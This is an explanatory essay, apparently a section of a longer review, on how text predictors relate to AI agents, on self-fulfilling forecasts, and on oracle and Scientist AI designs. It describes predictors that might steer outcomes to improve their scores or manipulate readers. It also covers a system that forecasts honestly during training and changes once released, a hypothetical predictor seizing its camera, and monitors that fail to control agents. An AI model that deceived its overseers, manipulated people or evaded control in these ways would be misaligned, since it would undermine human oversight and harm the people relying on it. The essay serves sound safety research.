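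In mathematics, programming and questions about images, Yue and colleagues found that the trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the original models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. The researchers read the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers to 25 school maths problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve.

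A later experiment supports the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 maths problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, object that pass@256 is a misleading measure of what a model learns from training. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts would almost certainly solve it in 256, so more training on that problem cannot raise its pass@256. But that training can narrow the range of solutions the model tries, which makes other problems harder to solve. In their experiment, 15 extra passes through the training problems raised pass@1 on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. When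 they trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above that of the original model.

Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that training over many rounds of action might bring new abilities. Zhai and colleagues tested this with their trivia agent, giving it 64 attempts at each question. On 100 questions that need one search after another, the trained agent solved 5 that it couldn't solve before training and failed 1 that it could. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The split was the same on 100 questions that need two independent searches. The combined split, 10 against 2, is uneven enough that chance would produce one like it or more extreme about 4% of the time. The evidence is suggestive but rests on a dozen questions and one small model. Much of the improvement came from the agent making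 better use of what it found, not from searching for different things.

The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on simple subtasks lets a model build long chains of reasoning that it never produced before. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts, so even 256 attempts will almost never include a success. If training raises the chance at each step to 90%, the model will succeed 12% of the time. By becoming more reliable at each step, it can now do something that nobody would have seen it do before.

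This makes the dispute less important for judging danger than it sounds. Outside a test, an agent may not get a second attempt, let alone 256, so reliability is much of the difference between an agent that can complete a long task and a model that can only explain how each step works.

The training works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) reports that small models, or models with little prior knowledge of tools, often fail to benefit. All the experiments described here used models far smaller than the leading ones, so they do not establish how much the largest training runs add.

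### How much computing power the last step takes

Outcome training at first used little compute compared with *pretraining*, the initial training on predicting text. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from early 2025, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. The paper also reports that OpenAI increased the compute for this stage more than tenfold between its models o1 and o3.

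The share has since grown, at least where figures exist. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, builds its Composer models on models that other developers trained. The marketing firm Digital Applied reports that Cursor used more compute on the later training of Composer 1.5 than went into pretraining the underlying model. For Composer 2.5, Digital Applied (2026) repeats an estimate that about 85% of the total compute went into Cursor's own training, which would be almost six times what the original developer used. Some of that training may still be in prediction, since *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains that Cursor also trains its models to predict more code.

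OpenAI publishes no such breakdown. The research firm SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of progress therefore came from later training alone.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives a reason to expect reinforcement learning's share of training compute to rise with the budget. It compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. With a small budget, using most of it for pretraining worked best, because reinforcement learning achieved little with a weak starting model. With larger budgets, extra pretraining brought smaller gains, and the best share for reinforcement learning increased.

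### Warnings that made agents fail

A system can also predict an agent's behaviour very well without being able to improve it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic that read an agent's steps so far and estimated the chance that the agent would fail. The critic's *AUROC*, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, was 0.94 across three agents on tasks it had not seen. Guessing would score 0.5.

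In the next test, whenever the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the scaffold either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the text. On questions that need several searches, one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, succeeded 64% of the time on its own but only about 38% of the time when the scaffold undid its actions. The other two agents did no better with the critic, and usually somewhat worse. The critic's AUROC for MiniMax-M2.1 was 0.90, which is high, though lower than for the other two.

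Whether intervening helps depends on three numbers: the share p of tasks the agent fails on its own, the share r of those failures that the intervention rescues, and the share d of successes that it ruins. The success rate changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d

The interventions ruined about seven of MiniMax-M2.1's runs for each one they rescued. Given the 26-point loss, this implies that in every 100 tasks the interventions rescued roughly 4 of the 36 failures and ruined 30 of the 64 successes. At those rates, intervening would help only an agent that fails more than about 80% of its tasks.

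All the losses on these questions came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to give a correct answer. Undoing that answer often made the agent abandon it and start an unnecessary search. The critic then intervened again, and the agent often did not recover.

The critic was trained on runs that nobody interrupted, so it could estimate how a run would end if left alone, but its training data didn't show how agents respond to warnings. As with the cancer prognosis, the forecast is accurate under the old policy, but using it changes the policy. Interruptions triggered by the critic were also little better than random ones. A second agent, Qwen-3-8B, succeeded 57% of the time with no interruptions, 51% with the critic's interruptions and 49% with equally frequent random ones.

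Better predictions of failure would help only a little. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that intervening on exactly the runs that would fail would raise success by 4 to 8 percentage points. Running every task twice and keeping the better result would raise it by 7 to 11, because nothing disturbs the agent while it works. Interventions did help on simulated household chores, which Qwen-3-8B nearly always failed, but by less than 3 points. A more capable critic that explained what had gone wrong might do better, though MiniMax-M2.1 failed even more often when given longer explanations generated by the same model.

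*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that a critic can also get a high AUROC by recognising hard tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and both are equally common. A critic that can only tell easy tasks from hard ones will have an AUROC of 0.90, although it cannot tell a failing run from a successful run at the same task. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), which studies coding agents, therefore recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure.

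### Knowing the best button and pressing another

A single model can also know what to do and fail to do it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had language models press buttons that paid out different unknown amounts. A good player has to try unfamiliar buttons before settling on one. A standard algorithm adds a bonus to each button's average payout, with larger bonuses for buttons it has pressed less often, and then presses the button with the highest total.

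The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, a 2024 Google model, to write out this algorithm, do the calculation and act on the result. It identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

Some of this behaviour seems to come from learning to predict text. When one button appeared repeatedly in the history, the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, pressed it up to 96% of the time, regardless of the reward. Schmied and colleagues suggest that this bias comes from pretraining. Expecting a repeated word to appear again is useful for predicting text, but repetition is a poor reason to choose a button.

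Reinforcement learning on the payouts narrowed the gap. The share of buttons that the 2-billion-parameter model tried rose by 12 percentage points, and it earned more. Similar training raised its average tic-tac-toe score against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win. The researchers trained only models smaller than the one that had failed to act on its own calculations, so they did not directly show that training fixes that failure.

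A few lines of ordinary code in the scaffold helped even more. When the code made the models press every button once before choosing freely, the 27-billion-parameter model played almost as well as the standard algorithm. Having the models copy the algorithm's recorded games also worked.

Newer models have a related weakness. They are still better at answering a precise question than at deciding which questions to ask, as the simulated greenhouses showed.

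### Forecasting skill and agent skill

AI forecasters have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer 2026 gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

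The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a separate test. (Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts.) Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when nothing relevant has happened. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, also cited professionals' large past lead on Metaculus, but Wilson's figures show that this lead has almost disappeared.

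Profits from betting or trading would be stronger evidence, because they require forecasts better than the market's. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports claims of such profits, but the claims come from the founders of forecasting companies, not from controlled tests.

Betting also requires more than a forecast. Suppose a system knows that an even-money bet has a 60% chance of winning, and can repeat it. If it stakes all its money each time, it has less than a 1% chance of having any left after ten bets. If it stakes half, its typical wealth shrinks by about 3% per bet, and if it stakes a fifth, its typical wealth grows by about 2%. The forecast is the same in all three cases. Staking a share 2p − 1 of the money on an even-money bet with chance p of winning gives the fastest long-run growth. This rule fits in one line of code, so here too a little code supplies what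 the forecast lacks.

Long, open-ended projects are harder to reduce to a rule. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early evidence from the InnovationEval test that AI cannot yet automate AI research. Models can therefore match top forecasters before they can carry out a whole research project. But they do not need that level of skill to cause trouble. In September 2026, Anthropic described how Claude models, which were built from text predictors, had broken into real outside systems during security tests.

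Forecasting and agentic skills have both risen quickly since 2025, but this doesn't show that better forecasting produces better agents. Larger pretraining runs and reinforcement learning on reasoning could each improve both skills, even if neither skill contributed to the other. The forecasting bots are also partly agents, since many of them search for news before they answer.

The timing of progress is some evidence for a shared cause. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026 that OpenAI's progress on this scale roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so in late 2025. The blogger thinks reinforcement learning may have given both companies the same boost at different times. Others attribute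 Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help with its research. The index also can't be used to tell whether forecasting and acting improved together, because it merges the scores that one would need to compare.

Separating these explanations requires changing predictive skill while keeping the rest of the process the same. Cursor came close to this. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush reports that models that predicted code better after pretraining also became better agents after reinforcement learning. This is evidence that prediction contributes to agency, at least within programming. It does not show that a system trained to forecast elections would become better at running a campaign.

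### The planning overhang

These results bear on the argument that strong predictors could create a *planning overhang* if they arrive before capable agents. The analogy is with a *hardware overhang*, which builds up when computers improve faster than the software that could exploit them, so that the right program is powerful as soon as it is written. Similarly, predictors may pursue nothing themselves, but once somebody builds an agent with goals, it can consult them or be built from them. People would then miss the period in which agents are weak and their mistakes are small enough to learn from.

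Several findings in this section favour the argument. If Yue and colleagues are right, the predictor already has much of an agent's reasoning ability, and further training mainly makes that ability dependable. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, this training cost less than a twentieth as much as pretraining, and Rush's finding suggests that a better predictor gives it a better starting point.

But an overhang requires predictors to improve for a long time without anyone turning them into agents. Commercial pressure has so far prevented this, because companies turn new models into agents almost at once, and people have been able to watch agents fail at each level of ability. The argument is stronger if developers keep building better predictors and deliberately don't turn them into agents.

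Turning a predictor into an agent may also take more work than is assumed in the argument. Cursor apparently spent more on this step than the original developers spent on pretraining, although companies may keep spending because the results keep improving, not because an agent requires that much. Agents also need knowledge that no predictor can learn in advance, such as how an untested machine responds to an untried action. The failure critic shows that even excellent predictions about an agent can be useless for controlling it.

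Some people who accept the argument conclude that developers should speed up work on agents and slow down work on predictors, so that agents arrive while still weak. Doing so would bring forward the systems they fear. They also count only how predictors help agents, though people could use the same predictors to foresee what an agent is about to do.

Leaving out the step that turns a predictor into an agent also works only if the developer keeps control of the model. Once a strong predictor is public, its developer can no longer decide whether others add that step. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, which another company had released for anyone to download.

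## Predictions that change what they predict

A predictor can affect the world even if nobody turns it into an agent, because people respond to its forecasts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default on a loan and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. This differs from Lucas's example, in which households responded to a government's policy rather than to a forecast.

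Moore's Law began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving, but companies then planned around it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Gordon Moore as saying that the law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because any company that didn't keep to the predicted pace would fall behind. A forecast can also make the predicted outcome less likely. According to *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a study of prediction markets, a candidate's supporters may stay at home if the market makes victory look inevitable.

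AI predictions can have similar effects. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which 201 people interacted repeatedly with a predictive AI system and saw whether its predictions about them came true. The system never updated its predictions, but they became more accurate because people's behaviour shifted.

### Forecasting a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's estimate p of the chance that a certain bank will suffer a run. The higher the number, the more depositors withdraw their money, so the true chance is

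q = 0.1 + 0.8p

An honest forecast has to be correct after people read it, so p must equal 0.1 + 0.8p, which gives p = 0.5. Mathematicians call such a self-consistent value a *fixed point*.

The expected Brier penalty for announcing p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p²

Replacing q with 0.1 + 0.8p gives

0.1 + 0.8p − 0.2p − 1.6p² + p² = 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p²

| Announced chance of a run | True chance | Expected penalty |
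|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The honest forecast has the worst expected score. A predictor that maximises its score will announce that a run is either impossible or certain, although both statements are wrong by 10 percentage points. The two announcements have the same expected score, but depositors face a 10% chance of a run after the first and a 90% chance after the second.

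The penalty is the sum of two parts, (p − q)² and q(1 − q). The first measures how far the forecast p is from the true probability q, and the second measures how uncertain the outcome is. A forecaster without influence can reduce only the first part, but this one can also reduce the second by pushing q towards 0 or 1. Announcing an extreme forecast adds 0.01 to the first part and cuts the second from 0.25 to 0.09.

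The logarithmic score makes the forecasts less extreme but still dishonest. It gives an infinite penalty for calling an event impossible if it then happens, so the best-scoring announcements are about 4% and 96%. The true chances after those announcements are about 13% and 87%, respectively.

Forecasting calm and forecasting a run score equally well in this example because it is symmetric. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses a curved response with three honest forecasts, at 10%, 60% and 90%. On that curve, announcing that a run is certain gets the best Brier score, even though the announcement makes the true chance about 95%.

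### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues name the two kinds of forecast. A model is *performatively stable* if refitting it to the outcomes it produced would leave it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would score better when each is scored on the outcomes it produces. In the bank example, 50% is stable, while 0% and 100% are optimal.

Retraining leads to the stable forecast. Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks and starts by forecasting runs at 0% of them. It sees runs at 10% and forecasts 10%, then sees 18% and forecasts 18%. Each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap to the stable forecast of 50%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the penalty function is smooth and curved enough and outcomes don't react too sharply to the model. Under similar conditions, the stable model is close to the optimal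 one when the reaction is weak.

When the reaction to a forecast is strong, the honest forecast and the best-scoring one can be far apart. In the bank example, retraining steadily makes the forecasts more honest but worsens their scores. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) also gives an example in which methods for finding stable models converge on the worst-scoring model. If the response has slope a and the honest forecast is 50%, the expected penalty for forecasting p is 0.25 + (1 − 2a)(p − 0.5)². The honest forecast therefore scores best if a is below one half and worst if a is above it.

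Social scientists once disputed whether honest public forecasts were possible. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people's reactions could make them false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that there are forecasts that stay accurate after people react to them. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that forecasters can also find such forecasts efficiently. This holds even when people react abruptly, if the forecaster can choose at random between several forecasts.

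The same paper shows that such a forecast may be worth little. In its example, the true probability is one percentage point above the announced one if the forecaster announces 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but has an expected squared error of about 0.25. Announcing 0% or 100% would reduce the error to 0.01.

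### Can a better scoring rule restore honesty?

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no other proper scoring rule guarantees that an honest forecast scores best. For every strictly proper rule, there are situations with exactly one honest forecast in which a dishonest one scores better. If people's response to the forecast is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth responses, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, except possibly when it assigns some outcome a probability of zero.

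Even when a forecast only weakly affects the outcome, an inaccurate forecast can score better than an honest one. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.14 + 0.3p, where p is the announced forecast. The honest forecast is 20%, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.16. Announcing 0% lowers the penalty to 0.14, although the true chance is then 14%. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, with two outcomes and the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast differs from the true chance by at most half the slope of the response, which is 15 percentage points here.

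For yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows a limit on how strongly people respond to a forecast can create a scoring rule whose best-scoring forecast is as close to honest as desired. But every such rule must penalize errors far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to offering a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and when the forecaster's influence is small, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to that influence.

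They also simulated 948 random situations, each with five possible outcomes. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of five numbers, and 0.15 away from the honest forecast.

Changing how the system learns works better than changing the scoring rule. Under suitable conditions, retraining leads to honest forecasts because each round treats the latest outcomes as fixed. Prediction markets come close to honest forecasts if each trader is too small to move the price much. When several forecasts are honest, these methods don't use scores to choose among them, but they can still end at a harmful one. On the curved response, retraining ends at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above.

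### Which kinds of training reward influence

A system that learns from a fixed record of past events gains nothing from influencing events, because its outputs during training can't change the record. If 30% of banks suffered runs after a newspaper had announced a 25% chance of a run, the best prediction for those cases is 30%.

Selection after deployment, however, can favor predictors that steer outcomes. Suppose a company runs 100 versions of a predictor, each for a separate group of banks, and keeps the versions with the lowest penalties. Versions that announce 50% average a penalty of 0.25, and those that announce 0% or 100% average 0.10. The company will keep the versions that steer depositors, even if it wants only accuracy and no version has any concept of steering.

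Krueger, Maharaj and Leike demonstrated this with very small learning systems in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). In one test, a system had to guess two random numbers in each round. Both averaged zero, so zero was the best guess for each. But if the system guessed above 0.5 for the second number, the first number would be exactly zero in the next round. The system could therefore accept a larger error in one round to make the next easier.

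Ordinary training almost never produced this behaviour. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the systems often learned to make the bad guess, even though the scoring had not changed.

The same behavior can arise without selection between copies. In a second test, one action gave a larger immediate reward and the other brought a larger benefit in the next round. The researchers removed selection and used a standard learning method that was supposed to consider only the immediate reward. In three of five runs, the system still chose the action with the later benefit 80–90% of the time. Because the system tended to repeat its actions, the learning method credited the current action with the benefit of the previous one.

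Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever it shows them. Selection among 20 copies made the predictions accurate sooner, but changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. The researchers built the users' reactions into the simulation, so it can't show how large the effect is on a real news site. They tried moving the copies between environments so that none would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the two small tests but not for the recommender.

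Selecting forecasters by their scores can also distort forecasts that don't influence what they predict. If every question in a contest depends on who wins an election, a forecaster who treats one candidate's victory as certain has a good chance of coming first, while one who gives honest probabilities finishes in the middle. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that developers who keep the best-scoring AI forecasters may reward the same strategy. The paper leaves open whether language models of the time used it.

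### Would a predictor pursue its own score?

A system trained only on past data could still exploit its influence if it had come to pursue a good score as a goal. Some AI safety researchers argue that very accurate predictors would tend to do this. Predicting hard things takes general problem-solving ability, and a system working on a forecast must make many choices, such as which evidence to examine and when to stop. Training shapes those choices to serve accuracy. If the system later became able to influence people or obtain more computing power, it would naturally use those abilities for accuracy too. In an extreme case, a system that predicts what a camera will record might take control of the camera and make it show a blank picture forever.

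Critics reply that training would remove such a tendency before it became dangerous. A system that begins to scheme will sometimes give a worse forecast now to make later ones easier. On fixed data, this adds error without making later forecasts easier, so training weakens whatever caused the error. Supporters of the argument answer that a capable system would recognise when it was in training and forecast honestly until its release.

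The critics then ask why training would produce that system. A predictor that performed perfectly in training and crashed on release would fit the data just as well, yet nobody expects to get one. This is a good objection to the claim that score-seeking is the default, though neither side has a proof. The objection doesn't rule out score-seeking because, unlike crashing, seeking accuracy could be a by-product of the abilities that training rewards.

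Ideally, a predictor would ignore how its own forecasts affect the world, a property called *consequence-blindness*. Hubinger and colleagues think it is unclear whether realistic training would favour this property. If no forecast in the training data affected its own outcome, a predictor that ignores its influence and one that accounts for it can fit the data equally well, so training accuracy gives no reason to expect one over the other.

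Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) made the worry about self-fulfilling forecasts well known among AI safety researchers. It concerns a machine trained only to predict accurately. An engineer explains that the machine does not distinguish its answer from the event it expects, so it has no special category for self-fulfilling forecasts.

The blog post *Predictors as Agents* argued that a predictor choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts would give whichever was easier to get right. For example, suppose Bob suspects that his colleague Alice is plotting against him and uses a predictor to forecast what she will do. If it predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace with her and she supports him.

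Its author later decided this was wrong. If the system forecasts a denunciation 70% of the time and support 30%, Alice will behave in those proportions, so the outcomes already match the forecasts. Further training improves the details of each forecast but does not make the easier one more likely. The author still expects simpler forecasts to become more likely, because learning systems favour simplicity. The correction applies to systems that fit their forecasts to outcomes, but a company that ran many copies and kept the best scorers would still favour the easier forecast.

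A predictor can also drift into a self-fulfilling forecast without pursuing any goal. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes operators who keep asking the same question while the system learns what it answered before. At the bank, its forecast of a run might be 10%, then 18%, then 24%, and eventually settle at 50%. By then the forecast matches the true chance of a run, but that chance has risen from 18% to 50%. Similarly, a system that treats another predictor as always right may revise its own predictions until that predictor's forecast comes true.

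### An oracle that is scored only when nobody reads its answer

An *oracle* is an AI system that can do nothing except answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, deliberately assumed the worst about such a system: it pursues reward, is extremely capable, and could persuade its users to release it. Their *counterfactual oracle* removes the reward for influencing people:

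1. Users ask a question whose answer an automatic system will be able to check, such as a share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives its answer, which nobody reads yet.
3. In most cases, the designers shut the oracle down with no reward, and only then do the users read the answer.
4. Occasionally, at random, an *erasure* hides the answer from everyone. The automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.

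The oracle is rewarded only when its answer stays hidden and can't influence anyone, so it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read the answer. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 20% when the newspaper publishes no forecast. The oracle forecasts 20%, and publishing this raises the true chance to 26%. The forecast is 6 points too low, but a run is only about half as likely as it would be if the newspaper published the self-consistent forecast of 50%.

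Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6, a forecast of 6 is correct if it stays hidden, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

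This inaccuracy is a serious defect in a traffic forecast that every driver will read, but it is useful in a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future dangers want the answer to prove false because they acted on it.

The design has other drawbacks. If erasures hide one answer in 100, the oracle gets feedback on only 1% of the questions, and users lose answers they may have needed. They can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even when the oracle's answer stays hidden. People may also behave unusually when they know an answer is missing. And the safety argument assumes that the oracle optimizes only for the reward on its current question.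 If it also optimized for reward on later questions, it could gain by manipulating the people who read today's answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which must choose from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. It can't write a persuasive speech, but answering "yes" when asked whether a bank will fail can still start a run. They recommend asking the oracle only questions whose best answer stays the same once people hear it.

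An oracle that predicts what would happen without its advice doesn't tell anyone what to do. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* suggests asking first what will happen if everyone ignores the forecast, and then what will happen if people take a particular action. This is useful, but a user who asks the second question about every available action and carries out the one with the best predicted result is using the oracle as part of a planner.

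Bengio and colleagues propose that the predictor treat its published forecast as set from outside and estimate the effects of each possible announcement. They combine this with consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of deployed predictions never influence which predictor is selected. In the bank example, the predictor would report that announcing p leads to a run with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. When several forecasts would be self-consistent, as with the curved response, ordinary code would choose among them using explicit rules that people can inspect.

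## Designs that keep prediction apart from action

People proposed AI that would only give advice, leaving others to act, well before strong predictors existed. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of superhuman AI, for thinking almost only about agents. He pointed out that most software is a *tool*. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to take or ignore, whereas an agent would also drive the car.

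The strongest case for tools is that a mistake in the goal shows up as an odd suggestion before anyone acts on it. The user can ask for alternatives, change the scoring rule or ignore the advice. The software has no reason to mislead anyone, because getting its advice adopted isn't one of its goals. People could also use tools to study a proposed agent before building it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute, replied that finding good advice already requires planning. Google Maps is harmless because road networks offer few strange options and drivers know what they want from a route. A tool that recommends how to cure a disease has to search through a vast number of long plans, predict how people will respond to each, and pick the one with the highest score. If the score leaves out something people care about, the chosen plan may sacrifice it, and readers may not find the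 flaw in a thousand-step plan that they could never have devised. The advice also affects its readers, so a system that picks the explanation with the best predicted result will pick a persuasive one, even if it is inaccurate.

Yudkowsky's reply shows that tools can be dangerous, although a person who reads a plan before it is carried out still has a chance to refuse it. The reply is weaker against a system that only estimates probabilities, because that system doesn't choose among plans or explanations. A person or another system then has to produce the plans.

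The essayist Gwern Branwen later argued that agents would outcompete tools even if tools were safer. One reason is that a person has to read and approve each of a tool's suggestions, so a company that lets its software trade shares or run a data centre directly will outpace one that doesn't. The other is that agents learn better, because they can choose what to look at and what to try. Suppose a machine has 1,000 settings and jams above a certain one. An agent that always tests the middle of the remaining range finds the limit in 10 tests. A learner that only sees the results of testing random settings needs about 1,500 on average, because it has to wait until the settings on both sides of the limit turn up.

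Companies quickly turned language models into agents, which supports Gwern's argument about usefulness. The evidence on learning is more mixed, because language models got much of their knowledge from text they did not select.

### Marking claims as claims

Scientist AI, Bengio's alternative to agents, is built around a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the predictor assigns 5% to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. A language model also produces probabilities, but they are for the next word, so they reflect what people write.

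Bengio and colleagues want to train the predictor on much the same text as a language model, after software has marked where each statement comes from. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems enter the data as facts. Every other statement enters as a record of what a source said and when. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The predictor can learn about the society from that record without learning the false claim as fact.

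Most questions about politics, business or people's intentions have no verified answers in the data. So when the data contain a claim, the predictor must also estimate whether it is true, because its truth is one possible reason somebody made it. Suppose a company announces that its new drug works. 20% of such drugs work, and companies announce success for 90% of those that work and 60% of those that don't. The announcement raises the probability that the drug works from 20% to only 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48) = 27%. If an independent trial then succeeds, which happens for 80% of working drugs and 10% of the others, the probability rises to 75%. Finding copies of the announcement on a hundred websites would barely change the probability.

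A user can then ask whether the drug works, rather than what people would say about it. This avoids much of the danger Hubinger and colleagues saw in predicting the work of a deceptive AI, because the user gets a probability instead of the text such an AI would write.

The design assumes that the factual form keeps its meaning in areas where the predictor has seen few verified facts. After learning from theorems and measurements, a predictor might treat "the drug works" as "a careful scientist would write that the drug works". The two meanings agree in most of the data but differ where scientists are mistaken. Researchers use the term *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) for the general problem of getting a system to report what it has worked out rather than what a person would say. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn the intended meaning, because one fact about the world can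 explain many measurements and claims, but they treat this as an assumption that still needs testing.

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) concedes that he can't completely rule out a drift in meaning and claims only a partial solution to ELK. The predictor might report uncertainty about something it has learned, but with enough data and computing power, its confident answers would be reliable. He considers this enough for safety because people can refuse any action the predictor does not confidently rate as safe.

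Another gap is that Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the software that would mark the data but do not provide an algorithm. Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a small share of mislabelled facts would make little difference. That is plausible for random mistakes, but less so for falsehoods that an attacker has planted. The paper leaves attacks on the marking software to future work.

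### An honest target

Training pushes the predictor towards the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability you get by combining a starting view of the world with all the data. The starting view, or prior, favours theories with short descriptions. In the drug example, the posterior after the announcement and the trial is 75%. The training loss is zero only if every answer matches the posterior.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior, the data and the class of models it can represent, but not on what would happen after it gave them. An honest predictor can still be wrong. If the drug doesn't work and the trial succeeded by luck, 75% is still the honest answer.

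Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a large part of human knowledge, so the predictor approximates it. It can answer at once, or a second component, the *Explainer*, can propose possible explanations for the predictor to evaluate and average over. Both routes should give the same result. If the drug has a 75% chance of working, a second trial will succeed with a probability of

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 62.5%

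If a predictor gave these numbers but put the chance of a successful second trial at 50% when queried directly, its predictions would be inconsistent. The training loss penalises such inconsistencies.

Ordinary language models already avoid many of these contradictions. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models without this training. In one task, a model read reports from several sources along with their track records. In separate conversations, it then estimated how likely a claim was to be true, how likely a certain source was to be careful, and how likely the claim was if that source was careful and if it was not. Across such tasks, the direct estimates of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from those implied by their other answers by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro contradicted themselves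 more, and the contradictions persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Longer reasoning did not make models more consistent.

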